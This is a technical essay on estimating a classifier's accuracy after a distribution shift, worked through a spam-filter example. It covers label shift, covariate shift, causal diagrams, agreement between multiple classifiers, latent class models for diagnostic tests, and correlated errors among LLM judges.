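In general, let p be the known probability that y = 1 at a given value of h(x), and r the share of inputs there that the classifier assigns to class 1. Its accuracy on those inputs is between

|p + r − 1| and 1 − |p − r|

The width of this range is twice the smallest of p, 1 − p, r and 1 − r, so it is narrow when h(x) almost determines the label. Knowing the overall class frequency is a special case where h(x) is constant. The formula then gives the 64% to 96% range we found for a provider who knows that 80% of email is spam.

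### Why the data can't pick out the invariant feature

Suppose half of the old server's email is spam. All the spam contains a link and comes from strangers, and all the ordinary email has no link and comes from people the recipient knows. On the new server, half of the email has a link and comes from people the recipient knows, and the other half has no link and comes from strangers.

The link filter is right every time if links still mark spam, but wrong every time if strangers still send all the spam. Both features predict the label perfectly on the old server, and each splits the email in half on both servers, so more data of the same kind would not help choose between them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives an example of this kind with points in a square. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) present a similar example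 as a choice between projecting the points onto the horizontal axis and projecting them onto the vertical axis.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that a known collection of features contains at least one with three properties:

- It keeps everything needed for the best possible predictions on the source.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same most probable label.

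We can test the first property with labelled source data and the second with unlabelled target inputs, but testing the third requires target labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if every feature that passes both available tests also has the third property, these data are enough to learn the best target classifier. Otherwise, for any learning method, there is a target labelling that fits the data and the assumption but on which the method's error exceeds the best possible by some fixed amount, with a probability that doesn't fall to zero as the samples grow.

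Unlabelled inputs sometimes determine which feature we want. If every email on the new server came from a mailing list, a kind of sender the old server never had, the sender couldn't be that feature, leaving only the link. Even then, the assumption determines only the most probable label for each target input. That is enough to calculate accuracy if labels contain no noise, but otherwise we also need the label probabilities.

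### Matching the distributions of features

A popular approach to domain adaptation trains a neural network to produce features that have the same distribution in source and target and also predict the source labels well. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a one-dimensional example that a close match and a low source error do not together guarantee a low target error.

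The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two distributions identical, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses the shifted inputs is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one of the two, so if its source error is 2%, its target error is 98%.

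We could instead have flipped the target inputs by replacing each x with 2 − x. The distributions would match just as well, and the labels would match too. We cannot choose between the two transformations using unlabelled data alone.

Matching feature distributions also forces errors when class frequencies differ. If the features have the same distribution on both mail servers, any classifier based on them flags the same share of email, r, on both. Suppose spam makes up 50% of the old server's email and 90% of the new one's. The error is then at least |r − 0.5| on the old server and at least |r − 0.9| on the new one, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier with 5% error on the old server must have at least 35% error on the new one.

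Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matches:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(features))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For the two mail servers it gives only 7 points, which is much looser than the direct calculation.

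They also trained such a network on three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfer tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose during the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but long training could also have reduced target accuracy for other reasons.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* attributes the problem to lost information. Even if covariate shift holds for the full input, it can fail for a feature that merges different inputs, just as it failed for links alone when the mix of senders changed. The paper bounds the target error by the sum of the reweighted source error, a penalty for target features that are rare in the source, and the effect of the discarded information. We can estimate the first two terms from the available data, but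 the third depends on the target labels. If links distinguish spam on the two servers above and a classifier keeps only the sender, the first two terms are zero and the target error is 100%.

### Causal diagrams that mark what may change

An analyst can use knowledge of how the data arise instead of searching the data for an invariant feature. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value from its direct causes and unobserved factors. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, add a marker that points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations, and call the result a selection diagram. The strong assumptions are about the unmarked variables, whose mechanisms must be the same in both populations.

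For the link filter, four simple diagrams give very different results. They all assume that no unobserved factor influences both links and labels.

| Arrow | What may change | Link filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From link to label | How links arise | 77% |
| From label to link | How much spam people send | 88% |
| From label to link | How often each class contains links | 34% to 66% |
| From label to link | Both of these | 0 to 100% |

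The row with 77% describes covariate shift, which is plausible if the label records whether users press the spam button and links lead them to press it. The row with 88% describes label shift. Where the accuracy is between 34% and 66%, spam still makes up half of all email, but links may have become more common in either class. If account type also influences links, and only the mechanisms for account type and spam may change, this is the sparse joint shift of the last section.

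In larger diagrams, we look for a set of observed features that makes the label independent of the markers, because the relation between those features and the label is then the same in both populations. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory assumes that source and target have the same variables and the same arrows, and rules called the do-calculus can then determine whether a causal effect carries over. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a version for p(y|x), in which the analyst observes only some of the variables in the target and so collects less data.

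The diagram itself is an assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim write that causal assumptions can't be deduced from non-experimental data, although data can contradict some of their consequences. All four diagrams in the table fit the two servers' observable data exactly. This doesn't settle whether knowing the arrow's direction helps us choose between shifts.

### Bounding the error when the diagram leaves it open

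Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, study what a selection diagram implies about a classifier's error when the diagram doesn't determine that error. They begin with an artificial example that has two labelled sources and a target.

The label y depends on ten yes-or-no causes. It is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips it 20% of the time. A variable w records whether the flip happened. It is almost always right in the sources, but random in the target. Another variable, z, equals y 90% of the time and w the rest of the time. The mechanisms for w and the ten causes may change, while those for y and z stay fixed. These are the errors of three classifiers:

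| What the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes, corrected by w | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The stated probabilities imply 1%, 2% and 50% for the classifier that uses w, and about 4.5%, 5% and 5% for the one that uses z. The published numbers look like estimates from a simulation.)

Correcting by w gives the best results on both sources but the worst on the target. Using only the causes of the label gives a stable but fairly high error. The best choice for this target is z, an effect of the label, so a rule of using only causal features would have missed it.

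Jalaldoust and colleagues bound the error over every target the diagram allows, using the fact that discrete variables have only finitely many possible mechanisms. For example, a binary variable with one binary cause can respond in four ways: always 0, always 1, copy the cause or reverse it. Unobserved factors determine how often each response occurs. The method searches over these frequencies in the sources and the target for the largest possible target error. The source frequencies must reproduce the source data, and unmarked mechanisms must have the same frequencies in the sources and the target. The researchers prove that with unlimited source data, this maximum is the tightest valid upper bound.

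For larger problems, neural networks replace the lists of responses, and the search uses gradient ascent. Any parts of the target distribution that are the same in the sources are taken directly from them, which leaves fewer parts to search.

In the example above, the reported worst-case errors are 90% for the classifier that uses w, 20% for the causes alone and 5% for z. The first and last are too low. The diagram allows w to always record the opposite of what happened, which would make the classifier that uses it wrong every time. If an odd number of causes is always present and w is always right, then w is always the opposite of y, and z is wrong 10% of the time. The theorem is about the true maximum error, and if a search stops short of that maximum, the real error can exceed the reported upper bound.

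Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested their method on images of handwritten digits, labelled with some noise by whether the digit is at least five. They coloured the digits so that red went with label 1 in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and allowed the colouring to change in the target. The worst-case error was about 95% for an ordinarily trained classifier and about 65%, still worse than guessing, for invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same across sources. A classifier trained on grey images had a worst-case error of 25%. Jalaldoust and colleagues matched that 25% by repeatedly finding the worst target for the current classifier and retraining on all the targets found so far. As they point out, the comparison is uneven because their method receives the diagram and the others don't.

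These bounds use no target inputs. With target inputs, the same diagram can identify the accuracy exactly. In the digit images, colour depends only on the label, and 75% of digits of at least five have label 1, compared with 25% of smaller ones. Suppose that in the target 30% of the larger digits are red and 70% of the smaller ones. If a is the share of red among images with label 1, and b the share among those with label 0, then

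0.75a + 0.25b = 0.3 and 0.25a + 0.75b = 0.7

so a is 10% and b is 90%. A classifier that predicts 1 for red images is therefore right only 10% of the time, and we can work this out without a single target label. The same approach gives the exact target errors of all three classifiers in the table. For each combination of the causes and w, the relation between z and the label is unchanged, so the confusion-matrix method applies.

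Jalaldoust and colleagues built the digit data themselves, so they knew the right diagram. They acknowledge that text and images are hard to reason about causally, and that requiring a diagram restricts the method to a narrow class of problems.

### When no feature is invariant

A predictor can carry over from source to target even if no feature has the same relation to the label in both. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three input digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. In the source, the label y is x₁ − x₂ plus noise that is zero 91% of the time, keeping only the last digit. In the target, x₃ replaces x₁. No subset of the three digits predicts y in the same way in both. But someone who knows which digits matter in each can learn noisy subtraction from the source and apply it to x₃ and x₂ without any target labels.

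This also makes every classifier's accuracy identifiable. For example, the classifier that predicts x₁ − x₂ is right 91% of the time in the source. If the target digits are independent and evenly distributed, x₁ equals x₃ in a tenth of cases. The classifier is right 91% of the time in those cases and 1% of the time in the others, so its target accuracy is 10%. If y still depended on x₁ and x₂, the accuracy would be 91%, but the target inputs could look exactly the same, so only the diagram distinguishes the two situations.

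Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend the idea to predictors that combine several source mechanisms. For example, a source with maximum, minimum and subtraction provides the parts for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They assume that no unobserved factor influences more than one variable.

Without a diagram, the method builds a predictor for every structure considered possible and uses labelled target examples to choose among them. The three-digit example has at most 98 candidates. In simulations, about five labelled target examples were enough to do as well as knowing the true structure when the intermediate steps were visible, and about 15 when only the final label was visible. When the target's last step was an operation the source didn't contain, the method did only as well as training on the target labels alone.

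## Can agreement among several predictors reveal accuracy without any source data?

Every assumption so far carries something over from the source, such as a labelling or a causal mechanism. If several predictors run on the same target inputs, we can instead assume something about the target alone, namely that their errors are independent given the true label. Among emails of the same class, knowing that one filter is wrong then doesn't help us predict whether another is.

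Take two classes, and filters that are each equally accurate on both. Suppose three filters are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of emails, but nobody knows these figures. Two filters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of emails and disagree on 26%. The difference is 0.48. For filters with accuracies a_i and a_j,

agreement − disagreement = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

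The first and third filters give 0.32, and the second and third give 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve the first filter and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other accuracies:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first filter's accuracy is 90%. We only had to count agreements.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Swapping the meanings of "spam" and "ordinary" turns one solution into the other without changing any observation. The identified set for the first filter is therefore 10% and 90%. To choose between them, we need to assume that at least one filter beats chance.

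Two filters would not be enough. A difference of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. If both filters beat chance, we know only that each is right at least 74% of the time.

### When error rates differ between classes

The link filter is better on spam than on ordinary email, so it needs a more general calculation. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, provide one for two classes. Let q again be the share of spam, and d_i the gap between filter i's true and false positive rates. The covariance of two filters is the share of emails that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their answers were unrelated. With independent errors, it equals

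q(1 − q) · d_i · d_j

Suppose the new mail server also runs a sender filter, which flags emails from strangers, and a wording filter, which classifies emails by their wording. The link filter flags 84% of emails, as before. Its output has a covariance of 0.027 with the sender filter's and 0.0324 with the wording filter's, and the covariance between those two is 0.027. The same cancellation gives q(1 − q)d₁² = 0.0324, so √(q(1 − q)) · d₁ is 0.18.

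To separate q from d₁, we need all three filters at once. If F_i is 1 when filter i flags an email and μ_i is the share it flags, then

E[(F₁ − μ₁)(F₂ − μ₂)(F₃ − μ₃)] = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) · d₁d₂d₃

On this server the average is about −0.013. Dividing it by the product of the three values √(q(1 − q)) · d_i gives (1 − 2q)/√(q(1 − q)) = −2.67, so q must be 0.9. Then d₁ is 0.6, and to flag 84% of all email the link filter must flag 90% of spam and 30% of ordinary email, which makes its accuracy 88%.

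The label-shift estimate was the same, but it used the 90% and 30% from the old server. If people had started using links differently, the estimate from agreement would still be right, but the label-shift estimate would not.

The three filters can produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: q and two error rates for each filter. The data therefore provide almost no check on the independence assumption, although an impossible solution, such as an accuracy above 100%, would show that the assumption is false. Jaffe and colleagues determine which class is which by assuming that more than half of the classifiers have above-chance accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

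### Doctors and diagnostic tests

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often people compiling patient records make mistakes, without knowing the patients' true responses. The label-shift method uses the EM algorithm to estimate class frequencies, and Dawid and Skene used it to estimate error rates as well. Jaffe and colleagues point out that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the best solution.

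Diagnostic tests often lack a gold standard, a reference test that is always right. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate their error rates without one if we apply both to two populations with different disease rates. Each population gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: the two disease rates and two error rates for each test. If the disease rates were equal, the second population would only repeat the first one's numbers.

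The tests must also have the same error rates in both populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* notes. This is similar to label shift, except that neither population has labels. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, R tests require at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, which is two for two tests and one for three. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the approach to machine-learning classifiers, including those that process streaming data.

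### Three views of one input

Steinhardt and Liang apply the idea to the parts of a single model. They split the input into three views, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which must be independent given the label in the target. For an email, these might be its links, its sender and its wording. The model can be as complicated as we like within each view, but its loss must have the form

loss = A(x) − g₁(x₁, y) − g₂(x₂, y) − g₃(x₃, y)

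where g_v is the score that view v gives to label y, and A depends only on the input. For example, a neural network can compute separate scores from each view and add them up before turning them into probabilities. Its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, has this form.

Let h_v be the list of scores that view v gives to the k classes, and let M_v be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average score for class i when the true class is j. If each view gives a score of 1 to its predicted class and 0 to the others, M_v is its confusion matrix. With q again standing for the list of class frequencies, independence implies three moment equations:

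E[h_v] = M_v q

E[h_v h_wᵀ] = M_v diag(q) M_wᵀ, for two different views v and w

E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃]_abc = Σⱼ q_j · (M₁)_aj · (M₂)_bj · (M₃)_cj

We can estimate the left-hand sides from unlabelled inputs, because they are averages of scores, of products of two scores and of products of three. The last equation describes a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Each class contributes to it the product of one column from each matrix, and tensor decomposition splits the table into these k contributions. The split is unique, except for the order of the classes, if the columns of each M_v are linearly independent. Two views are not enough, because there are usually many ways to split a two-dimensional table.

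Once we know the matrices and the class frequencies, the average loss is

E[A(x)] − Σⱼ q_j · [(M₁)_jj + (M₂)_jj + (M₃)_jj]

Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, we can estimate each M_v and q to within ε, up to the order of the classes, from

m = poly(k, 1/q_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

unlabelled inputs, where poly stands for some polynomial. The number needed grows with the number of classes k, roughly as its cube in practice. It also grows if the rarest class, with frequency q_min, is very rare, or if the scores are large, as measured by their average total square τ. Finally, λ is the smallest singular value of any M_v, which is close to zero when some view barely distinguishes the classes. If a view carried no information about the label, λ would be zero and no sample would be large enough.

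The formula doesn't include the number of input features or the source distribution, so the target could consist entirely of inputs that never occur in the source. To match the recovered classes to their names, Steinhardt and Liang choose the order that gives the lowest loss. This order is correct if, within each class, the true label has the lowest average loss. Otherwise the estimate may be too optimistic.

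The method extends to losses that are sums of products with one factor per view, including the error rate of a majority vote among three classifiers. For the filters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the vote would be right 90.2% of the time. The method also extends to sequences, where the observations before, at and after a given moment can serve as the three views if they are independent given the hidden state at that moment.

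One test of the method used images of handwritten digits. Each image combined three randomly drawn images of the same digit, with every third pixel taken from each. The brightness of the pixels was then changed according to their distance from the centre, with distortions ranging from small to large. Using 10,000 test images, the method estimated the loss accurately across this range. A model retrained with the same approach, without new labels, did worse than the original on small distortions but much better on large ones. Because the images were built to guarantee three independent views, the experiment shows that the algorithm works when the independence assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

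### Shared errors look like correctness

Three copies of the same filter always agree, so the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%, even if they were wrong about half of all emails.

Partly shared errors cause the same problem. Suppose all three filters misclassify the same 20% of emails, and on the rest each filter is independently right 90% of the time. Each filter's accuracy is then 72%. For every pair, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.712, so the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 92%.

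If only some of the predictors share errors, the others can look worse than they are. The earlier filters had accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If the last two are both wrong on 10% of emails, instead of the 6% expected from independent errors, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the estimated accuracies become 81%, 89% and 76%. The second filter now appears to be the best, and we cannot detect the mistake from the three agreement rates alone.

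Diagnostic tests often share errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and that another infection can cause false positives on several tests at once. Two tests based on the same biological mechanism are also likely to fail on the same patients.

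*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) used simulations to measure the effect of wrongly assuming independence. Two of the four simulated tests had correlated results among people with the disease. A model that assumed independence overestimated, by a median of 9.4 percentage points, the share of sick people those two tests detect. It also tended to underestimate how often the other two correctly cleared healthy people. With 5,000 patients, the 95% intervals for the overestimated rates contained the true value only about 5% of the time, because a larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

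Four tests give 15 independent numbers, and a model that assumes independence has nine unknowns, so its fit can be partly checked. The usual check flags pairs of tests whose correlation the model fails to explain. But it flagged the correlated pair in only 12% of datasets, and flagged the other two tests, which were independent, in 65%. The estimated error rates had shifted to fit the strongest agreement, which moved the misfit elsewhere. The check worked properly in some cases where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated pair.

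### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same misleading patterns and label errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds shared architectures and prompts as causes of shared errors when large language models (LLMs) act as judges. Even models with nothing in common will fail together if some inputs are harder than others of the same class.

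Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for which company built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which suggests that better models will not make the independence assumption more realistic.

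A panel of models can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

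That study used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The annotators often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be disputed labels. But grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap.

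Models also make correlated errors in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three LLMs, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

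When one model grades another without an answer key, it counts their shared errors as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model got 41% and Llama got 51%.

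### Can we allow for some dependence?

If we assume nothing about how the predictors' errors depend on each other, their agreement can't reveal their accuracy. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the share of positive cases could then be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models we use. The models' answers might have the same joint distribution in both classes, and would then carry no information about the label. It doesn't help to assume that positive cases receive at least as many positive answers as negative cases do, because the two distributions could still be the same.

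Steinhardt and Liang show that the views can be dependent in some ways, as long as they are independent within subclasses of each label, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. If links and senders differ between business and personal accounts, we could treat business spam, personal spam and the two kinds of ordinary email as four subclasses. Each view would then have to distinguish all four, which a filter that outputs only yes or no cannot do. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether the risk can be estimated when the views are not completely independent.

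Keddie and colleagues instead give each patient a hidden value, such as severity, that makes several tests more or less likely to detect the disease. They recommend allowing for this dependence even when it is unclear whether it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. However, they tested this on simulated patients who followed the formula used in the most general model, which real patients may not follow.

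Dependence can even be informative if we know its form. Balasubramanian and colleagues study a model in which every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label is, but the judges tend to vote together in one class and not in the other. With many judges, a method that uses how strongly they agree makes almost no errors, while a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. This result assumes the pattern of dependence is known, so it doesn't show that the pattern could be learned from unlabelled data.

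Logical rules can also expose errors without assuming that classifiers err independently. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some classes exclude each other. If one classifier labels a word as a city and another labels it as a person, at least one must be wrong. If this happens for 10% of words, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%. The method combines such conflicts with the assumption that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real datasets. Relying on agreement can still give wrong estimates when classifiers share errors that break no rule.

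Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive bounds from limits on the error rates that were validated elsewhere. If we know that the link filter flags at least 85% of spam and passes at least 60% of ordinary email, and it flags 84% of email on the new server, then spam makes up between 73% and 99% of that email, and the filter's accuracy is at least 84%. These bounds hold however the filters' errors are related, but the 85% and 60% must come from labelled emails, and we have to assume that they still apply on the new server.

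## Can the data show which assumption holds, and how many labels would settle it?

The link filter classified 80% of email correctly on the old server. On the new one, its accuracy is 77% if covariate shift holds and 88% if label shift holds. Both figures come from the same observations, so the provider can't tell whether the filter has got worse or better.

| Share of all emails | Old server | New server, covariate shift | New server, label shift |
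|---|---|---|---|
| Link, spam (filter right) | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| Link, ordinary (filter wrong) | 15% | 21% | 3% |
| No link, ordinary (filter right) | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| No link, spam (filter wrong) | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Filter's accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

Reporting the midpoint, 82.5%, gives an error of 5.5 points whichever assumption holds, and no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. Many estimators implicitly rely on one of the assumptions. For example, if the filter's confidence scores are calibrated on the old server, they average 77% over the new emails, so reporting average confidence here amounts to assuming covariate shift.

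### Why the two answers differ

Garg and colleagues show the conflict with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions, φ₀ for class 0 and φ₁ for class 1, with variance 1 and different means. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two distributions, with β in place of α. Label shift, in which class 0's share changes from α to β, and covariate shift both fit these data exactly.

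The two assumptions reweight the source mistakes differently. Covariate shift uses the weight p_t(x)/p_s(x), while label shift uses β/α for class 0 and (1 − β)/(1 − α) for class 1. Substituting the two mixtures for p_s and p_t and subtracting gives

error under covariate shift − error under label shift = (α − β) · (B₁ − B₀)

Here B₁ is the total of φ₀(x)φ₁(x)/p_s(x) over the inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1, and B₀ is the same total over those it assigns to class 0. This ratio is large for inputs that both classes produce often. If class 1 has become more common, these inputs become more likely to belong to class 1 under label shift. A classifier that assigns most of them to class 1 is therefore more accurate under label shift than under covariate shift.

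The formula requires only that the target inputs be a mixture of the two source classes, whether or not the classes follow normal curves, so it also works for the mail server. Emails with links contribute 0.3 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.45 to B₁, and emails without them contribute 0.7 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.175 to B₀. Ordinary email falls from 50% to 10%, so the formula gives 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.175) = 0.11, which is the 11-point difference between the two accuracies.

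The two errors can be equal for some classifiers, although Garg and colleagues state that they differ for every classifier. Their derivation has the wrong sign in its second term, and with the correct sign the two parts can cancel. For example, suppose the means are at −1 and 1, and class 0 falls from 50% to 10% of inputs. A classifier with its cut-off at 0 splits the ambiguous inputs evenly, and its accuracy is 84% under both assumptions. With the cut-off at 1, accuracy is 69% under covariate shift and 55% under label shift.

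The corollary that no method can be right under both shifts still holds, because a single classifier with two possible accuracies is enough to prove it. It is worth calculating both figures, though. If they agree, the choice between these two assumptions doesn't matter for that classifier, although a joint shift could make both figures wrong.

### What unlabelled inputs can rule out

Lecestre points out that under label shift, source and target inputs are mixtures of the same class distributions and differ only in their proportions. Links appear in 30% of ordinary email and 90% of spam, so they must appear in between 30% and 90% of any mixture of the two. The observed share of 84% is consistent with label shift, but a share outside that range, such as the 95% that implied a spam rate of 108%, would refute it.

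More detailed inputs make the test stricter. Suppose again that recipients know the sender of 10% of spam and 60% of ordinary email, whether or not it contains a link. If 84% of email contains links, label shift implies that 90% of email is spam and therefore that 15% comes from known senders. If 40% actually comes from known senders, the label shift assumption is false.

Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift as long as overlap holds, meaning that every target input also occurs in the source. Any mix of such inputs, combined with the source's label probabilities for each input, is a possible target under covariate shift. For the same reason, unlabelled data cannot support the assumption either. Rejecting label shift does not establish covariate shift, because the cause could be a joint shift, which Chen and colleagues say is common in real data.

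*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) turns the mixture condition into a statistical test. The test reduces each input to a score, such as the classifier's estimated probability of spam. It then finds the mixture of the two source score distributions closest to the target score distribution and measures the remaining distance. Simulated data that satisfy label shift show how large a distance chance alone would produce. A much larger distance is evidence against label shift.

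A target can pass this test when label shift is false. In one of the paper's simulated cases, source scores follow a normal curve centred on 0 for class 0 and on 2 for class 1. In the target, 60% of examples belong to class 1 and keep their curve, but the curve for class 0 can move. If it moves to 2, all target scores follow the source curve for class 1. The target then fits label shift perfectly, with an estimated class 1 share of 100%. For a classifier with its cut-off at 1, the label-shift estimate of accuracy would be 84%, while the true figure is 57%.

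If the only input is whether an email contains a link, passing the test is very weak evidence, because most shares of emails with links would pass. Passing is stronger evidence when the inputs are detailed. If covariate shift held instead, the inputs would have had to change exactly as a change in class frequencies would change them, which would usually be a coincidence. But spammers could cause such a match deliberately. If they learned to write email that looked exactly like ordinary email, the new server would pass the test with an estimated spam rate of zero.

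Tests for a change in class frequencies assume label shift, and are easily mistaken for tests of it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, compare the classifier's predictions on source and target data and interpret a difference as a change in class frequencies. This interpretation requires p(x|y) to stay fixed, as Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) explain in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*. The rise in links from 60% to 84% would trigger this kind of test whichever assumption were true.

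### Grounds from outside the data

Knowing whether the input causes the label or the reverse may help in choosing an assumption. Lipton and colleagues report a 2012 observation by Schölkopf and others that covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label, and label shift suits those where the label causes the input. The idea is that a cause can become more or less common without changing how it produces its effects. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the examples of diseases causing symptoms and objects causing sensor readings.

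Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease and the classifier flags 0.1% of all patients. In January it flags 5%. Suppose it detects 60% of cases, so that 60% of the patients it flagged in August were ill. Under covariate shift, 60% of flagged patients are still ill in January, and about 3% of all patients have pneumonia. Under label shift, 99% of flagged patients are ill, and about 8% of all patients have pneumonia. Label shift is much more believable in an outbreak, because the disease has spread while its appearance on an X-ray hasn't changed.

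Causal direction helps only if the mechanism has stayed the same. If the clinic also bought a new X-ray machine in December, pneumonia would still cause the image, but the label shift assumption could fail. Many inputs also mix causes and effects of the label. A patient's record may include smoking, which can lead to lung disease, and a cough, which results from it. For the mail server, as the causal diagrams showed, the direction depends on what the label records.

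Knowing how the data were collected can be more decisive. Suppose the old server's email had the same make-up as the new one's, but an analyst built the labelled set by picking 500 spam emails and 500 ordinary ones at random. The selection depended only on the label, so label shift holds by construction. Lipton and colleagues mention a common case, in which developers train vision systems on equal numbers of each class although real frequencies are rarely equal. If the analyst had instead labelled every email that contained a link and a tenth of the others, the selection would have depended only on the input, and covariate shift would hold. These conclusions don't require knowing whether links cause labels, but they fail if the underlying email has also changed.

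Past shifts offer a third source of evidence. A provider with labels from several earlier servers can calculate both estimates for each one and see which came closer to the truth. If the same estimate is consistently closer, that is a good reason to prefer its assumption next time, but only for the same kind of change. The kind of change can matter a great deal. Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, using only source labels, and compared the resulting prediction sets with those from a single shared threshold. The separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67% on corrupted photographs, but left it at essentially zero in the earlier example of human movements. They found that the source thresholds alone would not have shown which result to expect.

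### Testing the assumptions with labels from both servers

The covariate shift assumption, that p(y|x) stays the same, is hard to check against past shifts when inputs are continuous, even with labels from both sides of the shift. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) consider tests that wrongly reject an unchanged p(y|x) at most, say, 5% of the time, whatever the distributions are. They prove that when inputs and outcomes are continuous, such a test also detects any real change at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

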